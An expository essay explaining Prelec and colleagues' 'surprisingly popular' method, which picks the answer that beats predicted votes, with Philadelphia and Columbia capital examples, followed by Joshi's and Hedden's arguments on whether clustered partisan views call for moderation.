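Prelec and colleagues looked for a way to find the right answer when the majority is wrong. Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to RetailWire, only about a third of a group of MIT students got the question right. Giving more weight to confident people's answers doesn't help, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no.

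The researchers therefore also asked people to predict how others would answer. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree with them. People who knew it was Harrisburg expected to be in the minority, since they knew how tempting the wrong answer was. As a result, people on average predicted more "yes" votes than there were. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is "no".

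An example with two possible worlds shows why this works. In one, Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 90% of people say so. In the other, it isn't, but 60% still think it is. People know these two percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a "yes" vote between 60% and 90%. In our world the vote is 60%, which is lower than predicted and so indicates that Philadelphia isn't the capital.

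Prelec and colleagues also give a more detailed model, with ideal reasoners, which compares this question with another: is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? (It is.)

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
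| Yes vote predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Answer that beats its prediction | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different right answers, and only the predictions distinguish them. So no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, even when everyone reasons perfectly.

In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most average predictions were close to an even split and the method therefore usually chose the same answer as the majority. On art prices, the method in effect accepted a high price when about 25% of voters chose one, instead of requiring half.

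Prelec and colleagues note that the method can be used for questions whose answers nobody can check, including ones about public policy. But it can only be as good as people's information, and if the available evidence is misleading, the best answer given that evidence may be false. People could also cheat by predicting that few others will choose the answer they want to win.

Political opinions pose a further problem for the method, which works because people's predictions reflect how many would give each answer if it were true. People can also underestimate support for a view because its supporters keep quiet, or because they are cautious and guess a figure near 50%. In Riyadh, support for women working outside the home was much more common than the men expected. The method would pick that view, which may well be right, but the men were surprised because they had misjudged their neighbours,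 and their surprise was not evidence about women's work.

### Holding a party's whole set of views

Maria's argument is about one policy, while Joshi's is about people's views as a whole and seems to favor moderates. He lists nine American disputes, including abortion, gun control, the minimum wage, immigration and carbon taxes. He thinks these questions are mostly unrelated, so a person's answer to one doesn't commit them to an answer on another. Yet people's answers are correlated. In Simon Cullen's survey of 406 people, views on the minimum wage and on whether the police treat African Americans unfairly had a correlation of 0.44, about as strong as the link between height and weight among male students.

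If one side is right about all nine, the other side is wrong about all nine, which is much worse than ignorance would produce. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would get about half of them right, and would get all nine wrong only once in 512 tries. Joshi compares this with a hard physics quiz, where the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would be scattered. Nobody would expect a second large group to agree on the wrong answer to every question. When two such groups exist, Joshi thinks the better explanation is that neither side is reliably tracking the truth, and that people got their opinions from the people around them.

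A partisan could reply that the other side makes one deep mistake that affects all its views. An engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get many calculations wrong. Joshi accepts that this can happen, so he exempts Marxists, libertarians and others who derive their views from a single principle. But he doubts that either American party has one unifying principle. Concern for the poorest, for example, doesn't settle whether to raise the minimum wage, because economists disagree about whether that would help them.

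Joshi finds the most promising reply in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also rely on loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that the last three mislead people, and a conservative could say that liberals overlook them. Joshi suspects that the questionnaire behind the theory exaggerates the difference. For instance, it tests for sanctity with a statement about chastity, but liberals may have similar feelings about the environment. He leaves open whether the reply could succeed.

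If it fails, a partisan should moderate, and Joshi suggests three ways. She can become less confident, look for the evidence the other side relies on, or take less extreme positions, such as a minimum wage of $12 instead of $15. When the question is about an amount, becoming less confident can lead to a less extreme position. Suppose she was certain that $15 was best, and now thinks there is a 40% chance that her opponents, who want $7.25, are right. Her average estimate is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 7.25 = $11.90. This figure has the smallest expected squared error, though she doesn't think it is likely to be exactly right.

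Hedden argues in *The Rational Partisan* that Joshi has this backwards. The two sides agree on a vast number of questions, such as whether to ban slavery, which no longer seem political because nobody disputes them. So people who are wrong about all nine disputes could still be right about most questions.

He also offers a model in which being in a cluster is evidence of being right. Some people think for themselves and have a better than even chance of being right on each question, and the rest copy one of several opinion leaders. Suppose there are ten questions and each independent thinker has a 60% chance of being right on each. Out of a million independent thinkers, about 6,000 will be right about everything, about 4,000 will give any particular combination of answers with one mistake, and only about 100 will be wrong about everything. Because the fully correct combination is the most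 common, the independent thinkers cluster around the truth, and any other cluster consists of a leader's followers. Someone who learns that they are in one of two clusters, and knows nothing else about them, should raise their estimate of being right about everything from 0.6% to about 50%.

Hedden's model depends on people's errors being independent. If the independent thinkers all read the same misleading news, they will cluster around a mistake. He accepts that the model is unrealistic in many ways and that the cluster around the truth needn't belong to either main party.

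Hedden's model also narrows the gap between him and Joshi. When two clusters disagree on a question and nothing else shows which is right, a person's confidence in their answer should fall from 60% to about 50%. A partisan can think it much more likely than before that she is right about everything, and still have to be less sure of each disputed view. She can regain confidence by examining the evidence on a disputed question itself, such as the minimum wage, or if she knows that she didn't just follow a leader.

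Neither argument supports people who are moderate because they hold a mixture of views. Joshi's challenge doesn't apply to them, but he points out that this doesn't show good judgement, since it also wouldn't apply to someone who formed his opinions by reading tea leaves and ended up with five liberal views and four conservative ones. In Hedden's model, a person outside every cluster is almost certainly wrong about something, and should be only about 50% confident in their answer to each question that divides the clusters.
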